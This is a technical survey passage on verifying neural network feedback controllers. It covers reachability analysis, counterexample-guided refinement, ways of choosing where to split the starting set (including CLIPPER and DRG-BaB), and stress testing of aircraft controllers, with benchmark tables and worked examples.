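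The distinction carries over to control loops, but the guarantee that refinement ends does not. The suspect $x_0 = 1$, $u = 0$ is a spurious decision, since the plant equation holds ($1 + 0 = 1$) and only the network's command is wrong. The method of Vinzent and colleagues would never produce this suspect, because its solver checks each move against the real network, and no start in $[-1, 1]$ leads to 0.5 or above. Spurious paths arise in that method only when several moves, each possible from some state in its group, cannot follow one another in a single run. In a continuous state space, concretization exclusion would remove one point from infinitely many, so refinement could go on forever. Witness splitting at least divides the cell into two substantial parts, but the argument that refinement must end relies on a finite number of states.

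### Proofs that work from both ends

A reachability tool can also start from the target and compute which states lead into it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines these backward sets with forward ones. In its experiments, the system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. The two requirements need different kinds of backward set, because disturbances can send the same state to different places.

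For unsafe states, FABRIC over-approximates the set of states from which some allowed disturbance could lead to danger. The system is safe if its forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set also avoids this backward set. For goals, FABRIC under-approximates the set of states from which every allowed disturbance leads to the goal. The system reaches the goal if the last forward set lies entirely inside that backward set. If the approximations were reversed, the backward set for safety could omit a dangerous state, and the one for goals could include a state that never reaches the goal.

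FABRIC's under-approximated sets therefore concern goals and can't confirm a failure. An overlap between the permitted starts and the backward set of unsafe states is inconclusive, just as in forward analysis. In principle, the same construction could be applied to the unsafe set to find a region from which every run fails, and a permitted start in that region would be a confirmed failure. The experiments don't include this.

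To find a goal set, meaning a set of states that all reach the target, the method first computes a box guaranteed to contain every such state, and shrinks it by repeating the calculation inside the result. It then samples states from the box and checks which ones reach the target. A procedure called CRISP finds the largest box that fits within the convex hull of the successful samples. A state between two successful samples may still miss the target, so a forward reachability computation checks the whole box. If the check fails, the procedure tries again inside the rejected box. An alternative, SHARP, uses no samples and shrinks the outer box until the forward check succeeds. On the hardest benchmark, a rigid body with six state variables, CRISP found goal sets with about five times the volume of SHARP's in less than a third of the time.

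The main experiment measured verification time for three benchmark systems, each with a small, a medium and a large network. The forward-only column covers both parts of the requirement, since one forward analysis can check them together. FABRIC needs a separate run for each part.

| Benchmark | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
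| TORA (an actuated cart) | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle car | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s | 260–409 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

For safety alone, FABRIC was four to seven times faster than forward analysis on the car and about 1.7 times faster on the rigid body. For both parts together, it still saved time on the car but took roughly twice as long on the rigid body. On the cart, the extra work of computing backward sets outweighed any benefit. The experiments used a division into forward and backward steps that was fixed in advance, and the paper leaves finding the best division to future work. Forward analysis also verified the same systems, so the experiments show that FABRIC can make proofs faster, but not that it can settle cases that forward analysis leaves inconclusive.

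### Failing paths from stress tests

So far a run has depended mainly on its start. A real controller also faces wind, sensor noise and other vehicles, and a failure may need a particular sequence of them. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed and applied to the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, searches for the most likely such sequence. If $w_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p$ its probability density, the search solves

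$$\max_{w_0, \dots, w_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(w_t \mid x_t) \quad \text{such that } x_T \text{ is a failure}$$

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. It receives a fixed reward for a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance for a run that ends safely, and the logarithm of the probability at every other step. The failure reward does not depend on severity, so once the agent finds a failure, it looks only for more likely ones.

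The search returns a path that engineers can replay. If the simulator exposes its state, the path consists of the states and disturbances. If it doesn't, as with the ACAS X software that Lee and colleagues received, the search returns the sequence of random seeds that reproduces the failure.

A verifier can help such a search. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images in a flight simulator. In 400 random simulations without disturbances, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds. Each image has 128 pixels, too many for the agent to change individually, so it chooses only a limit on how far any pixel may change. The network verifier Marabou then finds the change within that limit that moves the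 rudder most.

The aircraft fails when it is more than 10 metres from the centre. The search found no failure when pixel disturbances were limited to 0.027 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). With a limit of 0.028, it found a path that failed after 26 steps. With a limit of 0.040, it found one that failed after 11 steps, and this shorter path was more likely despite its larger disturbances.

Limited searches of arXiv and the web found no published method that uses such paths to refine reachable sets, but doing so looks feasible. A refiner would first compare each disturbance with the limits in the verified requirement. If all of them lie within the limits and the model is the same, the path is a confirmed failure, and refining the cell around its starting state can't make that state safe. If some exceed the limits, the path doesn't contradict a proof for smaller disturbances, but it shows roughly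 how large a disturbance the loop can tolerate. For the taxiing aircraft, safety can't be proved in that simulator for pixel changes of up to 0.028, but it might still be provable for changes of up to 0.027.

Paths that end in a near miss would be more useful for refinement. At each step, the refiner could compare the simulated state with the computed set in the cell that contains it, to see where the bounds start to drift away from the simulated path.

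The search output isn't a perfect fit for refinement. Lee and colleagues start every simulation from the same state, so the search would have to treat the initial state as an extra disturbance to cover a whole starting set. A refiner can use a sequence of seeds only if a replay can record the states. A path's probability is irrelevant to a set-based proof, which must cover every disturbance within the limits, however unlikely.

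### Runs from a different simulator

The flight simulator in the taxiing study is far more detailed than the equations that a reachability tool can handle. A failure in the simulator may not occur in the verified model, in which case tighter sets can't help. The refiner should replay the run's initial state and disturbances in the verified model before using the run to choose a split.

Suppose the plant in the running example has a drift that the model leaves out, so that in reality $x_1 = x_0 + u + 0.6$. A real run from $x_0 = 1$ ends at 0.6, which is unsafe. The coarse computed set $[-1, 1]$ contains 0.6, so the run seems to confirm the overlap with the unsafe set. If the refiner uses the run only as a hint, it splits the starting set, tightens the bounds to $[-1, 0]$ and proves the loop safe. That proof is correct for the model, but the real plant is still unsafe. Replaying $x_0 = 1$ in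 the model gives $x_1 = 0$ instead of 0.6, which reveals the mismatch immediately.

The computed sets allow a weaker version of this check. They contain every state the model can reach, so a recorded state outside them proves that the model is wrong, provided the run had a permitted start and permitted disturbances. Here the check would detect the error with the refined set, which excludes 0.6, but not with the coarse set, which includes it.

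Some failures lie outside a proof's assumptions without showing that the model is wrong. Clavière and colleagues assumed in their ACAS Xu proof that the other aircraft never turns. If a stress test produced a collision with a turning aircraft, the proof would still be valid for aircraft that fly straight. To cover the collision, engineers would have to add turns to the model and rerun the analysis, because splitting the old starting set more finely would not reveal it.

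## Where should the set of starting states be split?

Smaller cells usually give tighter sets, but the tool must repeat the computation for every cell, so it matters where the cuts go.

In the running example, some cuts help far more than others. With states from 0.5 upwards unsafe, a cut at 0 lets even the coarse check, which bounds the command first and then adds it to the state, prove the left cell safe at once. In the right cell the command varies with the state. For a piece $[a, a+w]$ of that cell, the command lies in $[-(a+w), -a]$, and adding the two intervals gives

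$$x_1 \in [\,a-(a+w),\ (a+w)-a\,] = [-w, w]$$

The true value is 0 for every start in the piece, so the upper bound is too high by exactly the piece's width, $w$. A proof needs $w < 0.5$. Splitting $[0, 1]$ in half narrowly fails, because a bound of 0.5 touches the unsafe set, but splitting it into three pieces of width 1/3 succeeds. With the left cell, that makes four cells.

Simulation can show in advance how wide the pieces can be. Every run from the right cell has a margin of 0.5, and the excess must stay below the margin, so one run is enough to show that the right cell needs three pieces. More cuts to the left of 0 would not help. The number of pieces also depends on the bounding method, and a check that writes the command as a function of the state needs only the cut at 0.

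### Cutting where the bounds leave the samples

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, use simulated outputs to decide where to cut. Their algorithm bounds the outputs of a network on a box of inputs, by interval propagation. It works for any activation function that never decreases, which includes ReLU and tanh. They prove that the output box is wider than the true range of outputs by at most

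$$\gamma\, w, \qquad \gamma = \xi^L \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert W^{\{\ell\}} \rVert$$

where $w$ is the longest side of the input box, $L$ is the number of layers, $W^{\{\ell\}}$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$, and $\xi$ limits how steep the activation function can be. Halving a cell therefore halves the limit on its excess. But $\gamma$ is a product over all layers, so it can be very large, and a grid that is fine enough everywhere may need a great many cells.

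The algorithm avoids most of them as follows:

1. Enclose the input set in one box, bound the network's outputs for it, and put the box on a list.
2. Run the network on $N$ sampled inputs and draw a box around the outputs.
3. Take a cell off the list. If its output bound lies inside the sample box, keep the bound and leave the cell alone.
4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half, bound the outputs of both halves, and put both on the list.
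5. Stop when a cell that needs cutting is already narrower than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The result is the union of the bounds.

The samples are actual outputs, so any correct output box must contain the smallest box around them. Splitting a cell whose bound already lies inside this sample box can't shrink the overall output box. The narrow cells therefore gather where outputs come close to the edge of the sample box, while the rest of the input set stays in large pieces.

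Xiang and colleagues tested this on a network without a control loop. The network predicts the position of the end of a two-joint robot arm from its joint angles, each between 60 and 120 degrees. They compared the guided method with an earlier one of their own, which divides the inputs into a uniform grid. Both used a tolerance of 0.01, and the guided method ran 1,000 simulations.

| Method | Cells | Time |
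|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.4254 s |
| Guided by samples | 397 | 0.1423 s |

The guided method returned the same output box as the uniform grid, to four decimal places, with 2.4 per cent of the cells and in 3.2 per cent of the time. The test has only two inputs, few enough for a uniform grid to be practical. It also measures how quickly each method finds a tight box, which a safety proof may not need. Here the arm's end had to stay within a given rectangle, and the computed box had at least 1.8 units to spare on every side. A rule that stopped as soon as the bounds fitted inside the rectangle could have used fewer cells than either method.

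The pseudo-code in the preprint can leave a cell's outputs out of the result. The loop takes each cell off the list before testing it, and if the cell needs cutting but is already narrower than the tolerance, the loop ends at once. That cell is then neither on the list nor among the kept bounds.

The running example's network, $u = -\max(0, x_0)$, shows the consequence. Suppose the inputs range over $[-1, 1]$, the tolerance is 0.1, and the largest sampled input is 0.98. The sample box is then $[-0.98, 0]$. Repeated halving isolates the cell $[0.9375, 1]$, whose bound $[-1, -0.9375]$ extends outside the sample box. The cell is narrower than 0.1, so the loop ends and drops it, and the result is $[-0.9375, 0]$. That range excludes the command $-0.98$, which the simulation produced.

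The fix is to add the cell's bound to the result before stopping. The result is sound only if it includes a bound, however coarse, for every piece of the input set. A poor set of samples leads to unnecessary cuts, which waste time, but it doesn't affect soundness.

Ending the loop at the first narrow cell also leaves the cells still on the list with their coarse bounds. This is harmless, but it is better to continue processing them. The program behind the robot-arm results probably handles both issues correctly, since its output box matched that of the uniform grid, which drops no cells.

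### From the network to the loop

Xiang and colleagues then put the network back into its control loop. At each control step, their method computes the set of possible network inputs, bounds the commands with the guided algorithm, and passes those bounds and the current state set to CORA, an existing reachability tool for differential equations. CORA returns the states the plant can reach before the next command.

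The example is a car with adaptive cruise control, whose network has two layers of 20 tanh units and gives a new command every 0.2 seconds. The car ahead brakes, and for five seconds the following car must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its speed. The cars start at least 83 units apart, and the required distance at their starting speed is about 52. The method proved that the car keeps the required distance, using a tolerance of 0.1 and 100,000 simulations per bound. The experiment includes no run without splitting the starting set or with a uniform grid, so it doesn't show how much the samples contributed to the proof.

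In this method, the cuts only refine the bounds on the network's commands. The algorithm joins the bounds from all the cells into one set, and the plant step combines every state with every command in that set. In the running example, the coarse check already has the exact range of commands and is still inconclusive, so no number of cuts can produce a proof this way.

A cell has to stay separate through the plant step too, and preferably through the whole run. Everett and colleagues do this in their closed-loop version of the guided algorithm. It draws random starting states and simulates a run from each. At every step, it records the smallest box around the simulated states. It then computes reachable sets for the whole starting set over all the steps, and repeats the following:

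1. Choose the cell whose computed sets lie farthest from the sampled boxes (the distance can be measured at the final step alone).
2. If the cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, keep them and leave the cell alone.
3. Otherwise, cut the cell in half and compute the reachable sets of both halves from the start.

The loop ends when no cells remain or when it reaches a limit, such as a time limit. The result at each step is the union of all the cells' sets, including the sets of cells that still needed cutting. The loop either keeps each cell it takes up or replaces it with its two halves, so this version doesn't have the gap in the preprint's pseudo-code.

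The double-integrator test used in the first section's table of error measures also includes runs with the starting set split into 16 cells. The error is again the excess area.

| What the method splits | Bounds | Error | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network inputs, guided by samples | network and plant separate | 70,218 | 0.888 s |
| Nothing | joint, linear relaxation | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Starting set, 16 cells | joint, linear relaxation | 34 | 0.263 s |
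| Nothing | joint, semidefinite relaxation | 207 | 42.57 s |
| Starting set, 16 cells | joint, semidefinite relaxation | 12 | 670.26 s |

The method from Xiang and colleagues, with interval bounds on the network and a tolerance of 0.1, has an error of 70,218. Joint bounds reduce the error about 44-fold without splitting the starting set, and splitting it into 16 cells reduces the error by another factor of 47. With the split, the linear relaxation is six times tighter than the semidefinite relaxation without it, and about 160 times faster.

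The paper doesn't say which splitter produced the figure of 34, but the runtime suggests a uniform grid rather than the simulation-guided splitter that the paper introduces. One run on the uncut set takes 0.017 seconds, so the runtime of 0.263 seconds is about 15.5 runs, close to one for each of the 16 cells. The guided splitter has to start with the full set and compute two new cells after each of 15 cuts, which makes 31 runs, or about 0.53 seconds, plus the time for simulation.

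An earlier conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), points the same way. It reports the same kind of test, also with 16 cells, gives uniform splitting as its example of a splitting scheme, and lists the best scheme for closed loops as an open question. The journal paper shows the guided splitter only in pictures, in which the computed sets close in on the simulated states over successive cuts, and gives no error values for them. The table is therefore good evidence for carrying cells through the loop, but it doesn't show whether samples are a good guide to where the cuts should go.

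In the conference paper, the cuts also changed the outcome of a check. The requirement was that the first state variable never reach 0.35 and that the system end in a small square around the origin after five steps. With the linear relaxation, the check was inconclusive without cuts and succeeded with 16 cells. In that paper's earlier implementation, the cuts reduced the error from 848 to 19.87 for the linear relaxation and from 206 to 19.35 for the semidefinite one. The two were then almost equally tight, although the linear one took 10 seconds and the semidefinite one almost six minutes. The errors were probably close because few ReLU units change sign within a small cell, which leaves little for the better relaxation to improve.

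Since every cell needs its own computation, computing bounds faster allows more cells in the same time. For starting sets that are boxes, Everett and colleagues replaced the linear-programming solver in their method with a formula that gives the same bounds. On the double integrator, 16 cells took 0.265 seconds with the formula, while one cell took 0.229 seconds with the solver. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, 16 cells took 1.738 seconds with the formula, while one cell took 2.375 seconds with the solver.

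### Distance from the samples or margin to the unsafe set

Both guided algorithms measure how far a cell's bounds extend beyond the samples, which doesn't depend on the unsafe set. The alternative is to look at each cell's lower bound on the safety margin and split again only the cells where it is negative. Clavière and colleagues used a simple form of this in their ACAS Xu proof, splitting a cell again wherever the proof had failed.

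In the running example, both rules first cut at 0, then halve the right cell twice to get four pieces of width 0.25, each with $x_1$ bounded in $[-0.25, 0.25]$. The smallest margin these bounds allow is 0.25, so the margin rule stops with five cells in total. The distance rule keeps cutting because the bound on every right-hand piece extends above 0, while the sampled values of $x_1$ never exceed 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops when the right cell is in 128 pieces. If the lowest sampled start is $-0.98$, it also cuts the left cell near $-1$, where the bound extends 0.02 past the sampled values and the margin is about 1.5.

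A tool can limit this waste by testing for safety after every cut and stopping as soon as it has a proof, but this doesn't change which cells it chooses to cut. Suppose the unsafe states were instead those at or below $-1.5$. After the cut at 0, the left cell gives $[-1, 0]$ and the right cell gives $[-1, 1]$, so two cells are enough to prove safety. The distance rule would make the same cuts as before, because moving the unsafe set doesn't move the samples. In a loop with many state variables, the rule may use most of its cuts to tighten the sets in directions where there is no danger.

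The distance rule can also stop splitting too early. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz et al., 2022) describes a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where in the starting set it begins. Simulated runs take both routes, so the smallest box around them also covers the obstacle. If a cell contains starting states for both routes, its bounds may cover the obstacle and still lie entirely inside the sampled box. The distance rule would then accept the cell and never cut it again, leaving the check inconclusive even if every run is safe. The margin rule would cut the cell again because its bounds overlap the obstacle.

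The margin has a weakness too, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the cell is nearly proved or hopeless. If sampled runs from the cell have a large margin and the bound is slightly negative, a few cuts will probably be enough. If some runs come very close to the unsafe set, the excess has to become very small, and searching for a real failure near those runs may be more useful than cutting. Xiang and colleagues' limit on the excess gives a rough estimate of the width required. If the excess in the margin is at most $\gamma w$ for a cell of width $w$, and no start in the cell has a margin below $m$, then any width below $m/\gamma$ is sufficient. In the running example, $\gamma$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.5 for the right cell, which gives the width from the start of this section.

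Some signals need neither samples nor the unsafe set. One is whether a cell's computed boxes grow from step to step. In the running example, a piece of the right cell with width $w$ becomes a box of width $2w$ after one step, while any piece of the left cell keeps its width. A rule based on growth would therefore cut the right cell. In a loop that pulls neighbouring runs together strongly enough, the computed boxes shrink too, and later steps need no extra cells. Another signal is how much the network's command varies within a cell. The ACAS Xu networks choose from five turn rates, so wherever a whole cell leads to the same choice, the command is exact and only the plant can add excess. Both signals take little extra computation, because the tool has already computed the boxes and the commands. But like the distance from samples, they can lead to cuts in cells that are far from the unsafe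 set.

None of the experiments described here compares a distance rule with a margin rule on the same loop. The argument for the margin rule relies on examples like these, and it is strongest when the unsafe set is far from most of the reachable states.

### Cutting on the way back from the unsafe set

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set to choose which region to analyze. Like FABRIC, the method of Rober and colleagues over-approximates the states that lead to the unsafe set, and the system is safe if no permitted starting state is among them. In the obstacle scenario, this method can verify safety when forward analysis cannot, because the states that lead into the obstacle lie apart from the starting set.

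Running a network backwards is difficult. A ReLU unit with output 0 could have had any negative input, and the weight matrices may have no inverse. Rober and colleagues avoid this by starting without the network. They find the states from which some permitted command, whether or not the network would choose it, leads to the unsafe set in one step. They then relax the network over this region only, which gives a lower bound $\pi^L(x)$ and an upper bound $\pi^U(x)$ on the command. For a linear plant, the states that remain under suspicion are

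$$\{\,x \;:\; Ax + Bu + c \in X_T \ \text{ for some } u \in [\pi^L(x), \pi^U(x)]\,\}$$

where $X_T$ is the unsafe set and $A$, $B$ and $c$ describe the plant.

The running example works the same way. Suppose the permitted commands range from $-1$ to 1. A permitted command can take a start in $[-1, 1]$ to 0.5 or more only if the start is at least $-0.5$, so the region is $[-0.5, 1]$. Over this region, the relaxation with the flat bound gives $u \le 0$, so $x_1 \le x_0$. This does not rule out the starts from 0.5 to 1, so the check is inconclusive.

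Cutting the region in half at 0.25 solves the problem. On the left, $x_1$ is at most 0.25, and on the right, the network is linear and $x_1 = 0$, so nothing suspect remains. The advantage of cutting here is that the calculation never includes starting states below $-0.5$, and every cell is part of a region from which the unsafe set is at least physically reachable.

Everett and colleagues had already split regions like this for goal sets, using uniform grids from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 cells. With the coarsest grid, the computed set of states that provably reach the goal had clear gaps, because the relaxed commands for some cells varied too much for any state to qualify. The finer grids closed most of the gaps. Everett and colleagues suggested using simulation to choose the splits in future work. Rober and colleagues then developed a guided splitting algorithm for unsafe sets, and report that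 it reduces the excess faster than uniform splitting does.

### Cutting at later time steps

The methods above split the starting set or, in backward analysis, the region that leads to the unsafe set. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a verification algorithm that can also split the set of states in the middle of a run. It uses branch and bound, which computes a bound, splits where the bound is too loose, and repeats on the pieces.

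CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one large graph, with a copy of the network and of the plant equations for each time step. It relaxes the nonlinear parts of both and passes linear bounds through the whole graph. If the bounds don't prove the requirement and CLIPPER finds no counterexample in the cell, it chooses between two kinds of split:

- It can cut the range of one state variable at any step. One half then covers the runs whose state at that step lies below the cut, and the other half covers the rest. A cut at step 0 is an ordinary split of the starting set.
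- It can split the input range of one unit in one copy of the network. For a ReLU unit, a split at 0 makes the unit linear in each half.

Every run belongs to at least one of the two halves, so if both halves pass, the original problem does too. After a cut at a later step, each half needs new bounds for the rest of the run, calculated from its own smaller set of states.

One cut at a later step can separate states that box-shaped cells in the starting set can separate only approximately. Take a vehicle whose position $p$ and speed $v$ both start in $[-1, 1]$, and whose position after one step is $p + v$. Suppose a unit in the network switches on when that new position is positive. In the starting set, the boundary between on and off is the diagonal line $p = -v$, which crosses four cells of a 4 by 4 grid and sixteen cells of a 16 by 16 grid. A single cut at 0 in the position after one step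 separates the two cases exactly.

CLIPPER chooses its splits without samples. It passes the bound on the requirement backwards through the graph to find how sensitive that bound is to each state variable and each unit, then splits the range of the most sensitive one in the middle. For the plant equations, it moves the cut to the nearest line of the grid on which it has already computed bounds. This method is a margin rule because it uses the sensitivity of the bound on the requirement. It also determines which variable to cut, which the pseudo-code of the sample-guided algorithms does not specify.

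*Closing the Loop* tests CLIPPER on twelve benchmark problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers, after converting the plants to discrete time steps. In the four problems where the requirement doesn't hold, the test was only whether a tool could compute the reachable sets, and CLIPPER computed them for all four. It proved the requirement in six of the other eight. The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the strongest of the other tools in this test. A dash means the check was inconclusive.

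| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA (an actuated cart) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | – |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – |
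| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – |

CLIPPER solved every problem that any of the other tools solved. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, in which the set of reachable states turns as the vehicle changes heading. CORA's shapes can turn with the set. CLIPPER encloses each set in an upright box, which fits a turning set badly, so CLIPPER needs more splits.

In a separate experiment to measure the benefit of later cuts alone, CLIPPER ran on the unicycle and the rigid body, once with cuts allowed at any step and once with cuts only to the starting set. Both versions stopped at 96 cells.

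| Problem | Where cuts are allowed | Volume of final set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle car | any step | $5.40 \times 10^{-6}$ | 107.9 s |
| Unicycle car | start only | $7.39 \times 10^{-6}$ | 86.1 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | any step | $2.71 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2,619 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | start only | $4.53 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2,272 s |

With later cuts, the final volume was 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on the rigid body. Because the unicycle has four dimensions and the rigid body has six, the average side of the box was only about 8 per cent shorter in both cases. The later cuts also took 25 per cent more time on the unicycle and 15 per cent more on the rigid body. In that extra time, the version that cuts only the starting set could have handled more than 96 cells, which would have narrowed the gap. The reported results don't show whether either version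 settled a requirement that the other left inconclusive.

CLIPPER's choice of bounds involves the same trade-off between precision and number of cells as the formula that Everett and colleagues used in place of a solver. In a comparison without splits on the unicycle at step 15, CLIPPER's own relaxation of the plant took 12.4 seconds, while two alternatives that break the plant equations into simpler parts took about 88 seconds but gave sets 3.3 times smaller in volume. A tool with the faster bound could process about seven cells in the time the tighter ones need for one, so which bound is better depends on how much using seven cells tightens the result.

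## Can a spurious counterexample show which approximation to tighten?

Splitting a cell tightens all the bounds inside it, including many that were already tight enough. A failed proof gives more specific information through its spurious counterexample, the point where the bounds go furthest into the unsafe set. Comparing the bounds with the real run at that point shows which ones are loose there.

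In the running example, this comparison makes the cut unnecessary. The relaxation allows any line $a x_0$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on $\max(0, x_0)$. It follows that $u \le -a x_0$, and so

$$x_1 \le (1-a)\,x_0 \le 1-a$$

The flat bound used so far is the case $a = 0$. It lets $x_1$ reach 1, and the spurious counterexample is $x_0 = 1$. At that point the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the flat line gives 0, so the line is too low by 1. The line with $a = 1$ matches the ReLU there. It gives the exact bound $x_1 \le 0$, which proves the loop safe with one cell. Any $a$ above 0.5 would also be enough.

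Making a bound exact at the spurious counterexample does not always work, because the bound can become too loose elsewhere. Suppose the plant were $x_1 = 0.5x_0 + u$, so that $x_1 \le (0.5 - a)x_0$. With $a = 0$, the bound reaches 0.5 at $x_0 = 1$ and touches the unsafe set. With $a = 1$, it is exact at that point but reaches 0.5 at $x_0 = -1$. The best choice is $a = 0.5$, which gives $x_1 \le 0$, the true maximum. Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN therefore tune $a$ for the whole cell. In a large network, even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose, and the verifier then has to split the problem into smaller ones.

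### Choosing the unit to split

A large network may have thousands of ReLU units that a verifier could split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) introduces DRG-BaB, a splitting rule inside alpha-beta-CROWN that uses the spurious counterexample to choose which units to split.

Finding the point takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already computed a linear lower bound on the safety margin, $w \cdot x + b$, over a box of inputs. A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner of the box, so the method sets each input to its lower end where its coefficient in $w$ is positive or zero, and to its upper end where the coefficient is negative. In the running example, the bound is $0.5 - (1-a)x_0$. For any $a$ below 1, the coefficient of $x_0$ is negative, so the point is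 $x_0 = 1$. The method then runs the real network on this point. If the run violates the requirement, the search ends with a confirmed failure.

An exact solver could find the worst point of the relaxation, but exact solvers usually run on the CPU, while the bounds are computed in large batches on a GPU. The corner formula is faster but less precise, and it uses only the input box. Each split restricts the input of some unit, so after several splits a piece of the problem is smaller than its box, and the chosen corner may lie outside the piece.

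If the point is spurious, the method scores every unit $j$ whose input could have either sign:

$$\text{score}_j = \begin{cases} |A_j|\,\bigl(U_j(z_j) - \max(0, z_j)\bigr) & \text{if } A_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_j$ is the unit's input at the spurious point, $U_j$ is the straight line that bounds the unit from above, and $A_j$ is the coefficient of the unit's output in the lower bound on the margin. The score is the amount by which the upper line is too high at that point, multiplied by its effect on the margin. The method splits the unit with the highest score.

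A unit with a positive coefficient scores zero because the bound then uses the lower line, whose slope the verifier can adjust. The ends of the unit's input range fix the upper line, so only a split can lower it. In the running example, the margin is $0.5 - x_0 + \max(0, x_0)$. The only unit has a coefficient of $+1$ and so scores zero, and adjusting the slope is enough to complete the proof.

The paper compares two units with equal influence on the margin. Unit A has inputs in $[-2, 18]$ and unit B in $[-4, 4]$. A rule that splits the unit with the wider range would choose A. But at a spurious point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0, A's upper line is too high by 1 and B's by 2, so splitting B removes twice the error. The example is stronger evidence against using width than for using the spurious point, because a rule based only on the largest possible error, which is 1.8 for A and 2 for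 B, would also choose B. The point's location matters when B's input is close to either end of its range, where B's line is almost exact.

The experiments verified image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). BaBSR, the established rule, estimates each unit's effect on the bound without using a particular point. FSB tries promising splits before choosing one, which takes longer per split. The table gives the mean number of branches (the sub-problems that splitting creates) and the mean time.

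| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

DRG-BaB beat BaBSR on two of the four networks and lost to it on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and the least time on three. The means depend on a few hard cases, since the median problem needed at most 52 branches under any rule. On the wide network, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR in 83 per cent of cases, but a few very large searches raised its mean.

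Further tests measured the effect of each part of the score. Measuring the error at the centre of the input box instead of at the spurious point raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. Replacing the coefficients $A_j$ with ordinary gradients of the real network raised the mean from 8 to 310,939 on the deep network. Also counting errors in the adjustable lower lines raised it from 578 to 43,855 on the base network, over the problems that both versions solved. Most of the benefit therefore came from measuring influence through the relaxation and ignoring errors that the verifier can remove by other means. Using the spurious point reduced branching by about a third on the wide network and made little difference on the deep one.

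The paper deliberately leaves out control benchmarks such as ACAS Xu because cutting the input box works well for networks with few inputs, though not for image networks, which have too many. A controller with four or six state variables also has few inputs, so these results don't show that DRG-BaB would beat the cuts to the starting set described in the previous section.

### Discarding inputs that cannot fail

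A spurious counterexample is one point in a larger overlap between the computed outputs and the unsafe set. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) use the whole overlap to work out which inputs could have produced it, then discard the other inputs.

Their method encloses sets in zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and each direction has a factor that can take any value from $-1$ to 1. In the running example, the start is $x_0 = \beta_1$. Two parallel lines of slope 0.5 enclose the ReLU unit, which gives

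$$\max(0, x_0) = 0.5\beta_1 + 0.25 + 0.25\beta_2, \qquad x_1 = 0.5\beta_1 - 0.25 - 0.25\beta_2$$

The new factor $\beta_2$ covers the approximation error. The factor $\beta_1$ appears in both the start state and the next state, so a condition on the next state becomes a condition on the start state. The title refers to this link. The input set and the output set are both projections of the same cube of factors.

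Suppose the unsafe set began at 0.1. The bounds put $x_1$ in $[-1, 0.5]$, so the check is inconclusive. Even with the most dangerous error, $\beta_2 = -1$, the next state is only $0.5\beta_1$, which reaches 0.1 only if $\beta_1$ is at least 0.2. Starting states below 0.2 are therefore safe, and the tool keeps only $[0.2, 1]$. The ReLU unit is linear on that range, so a second pass gives $x_1 = 0$, which completes the proof without a split.

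For outputs $y$ with an unsafe set $Ay \le b$, the general condition on the input factors is

$$A G_{\text{in}}\,\beta \;\le\; b - A c + |A G_{\text{err}}|\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $c$ is the centre of the output zonotope, $G_{\text{in}}$ holds the directions that come from the input, $G_{\text{err}}$ holds those that come from approximation errors, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The last term gives every error its most dangerous value, so the tool never discards an input that really fails. The remaining inputs give tighter bounds, which may allow the tool to discard more. The tool splits a set and then applies eight rounds of this refinement to the pieces.

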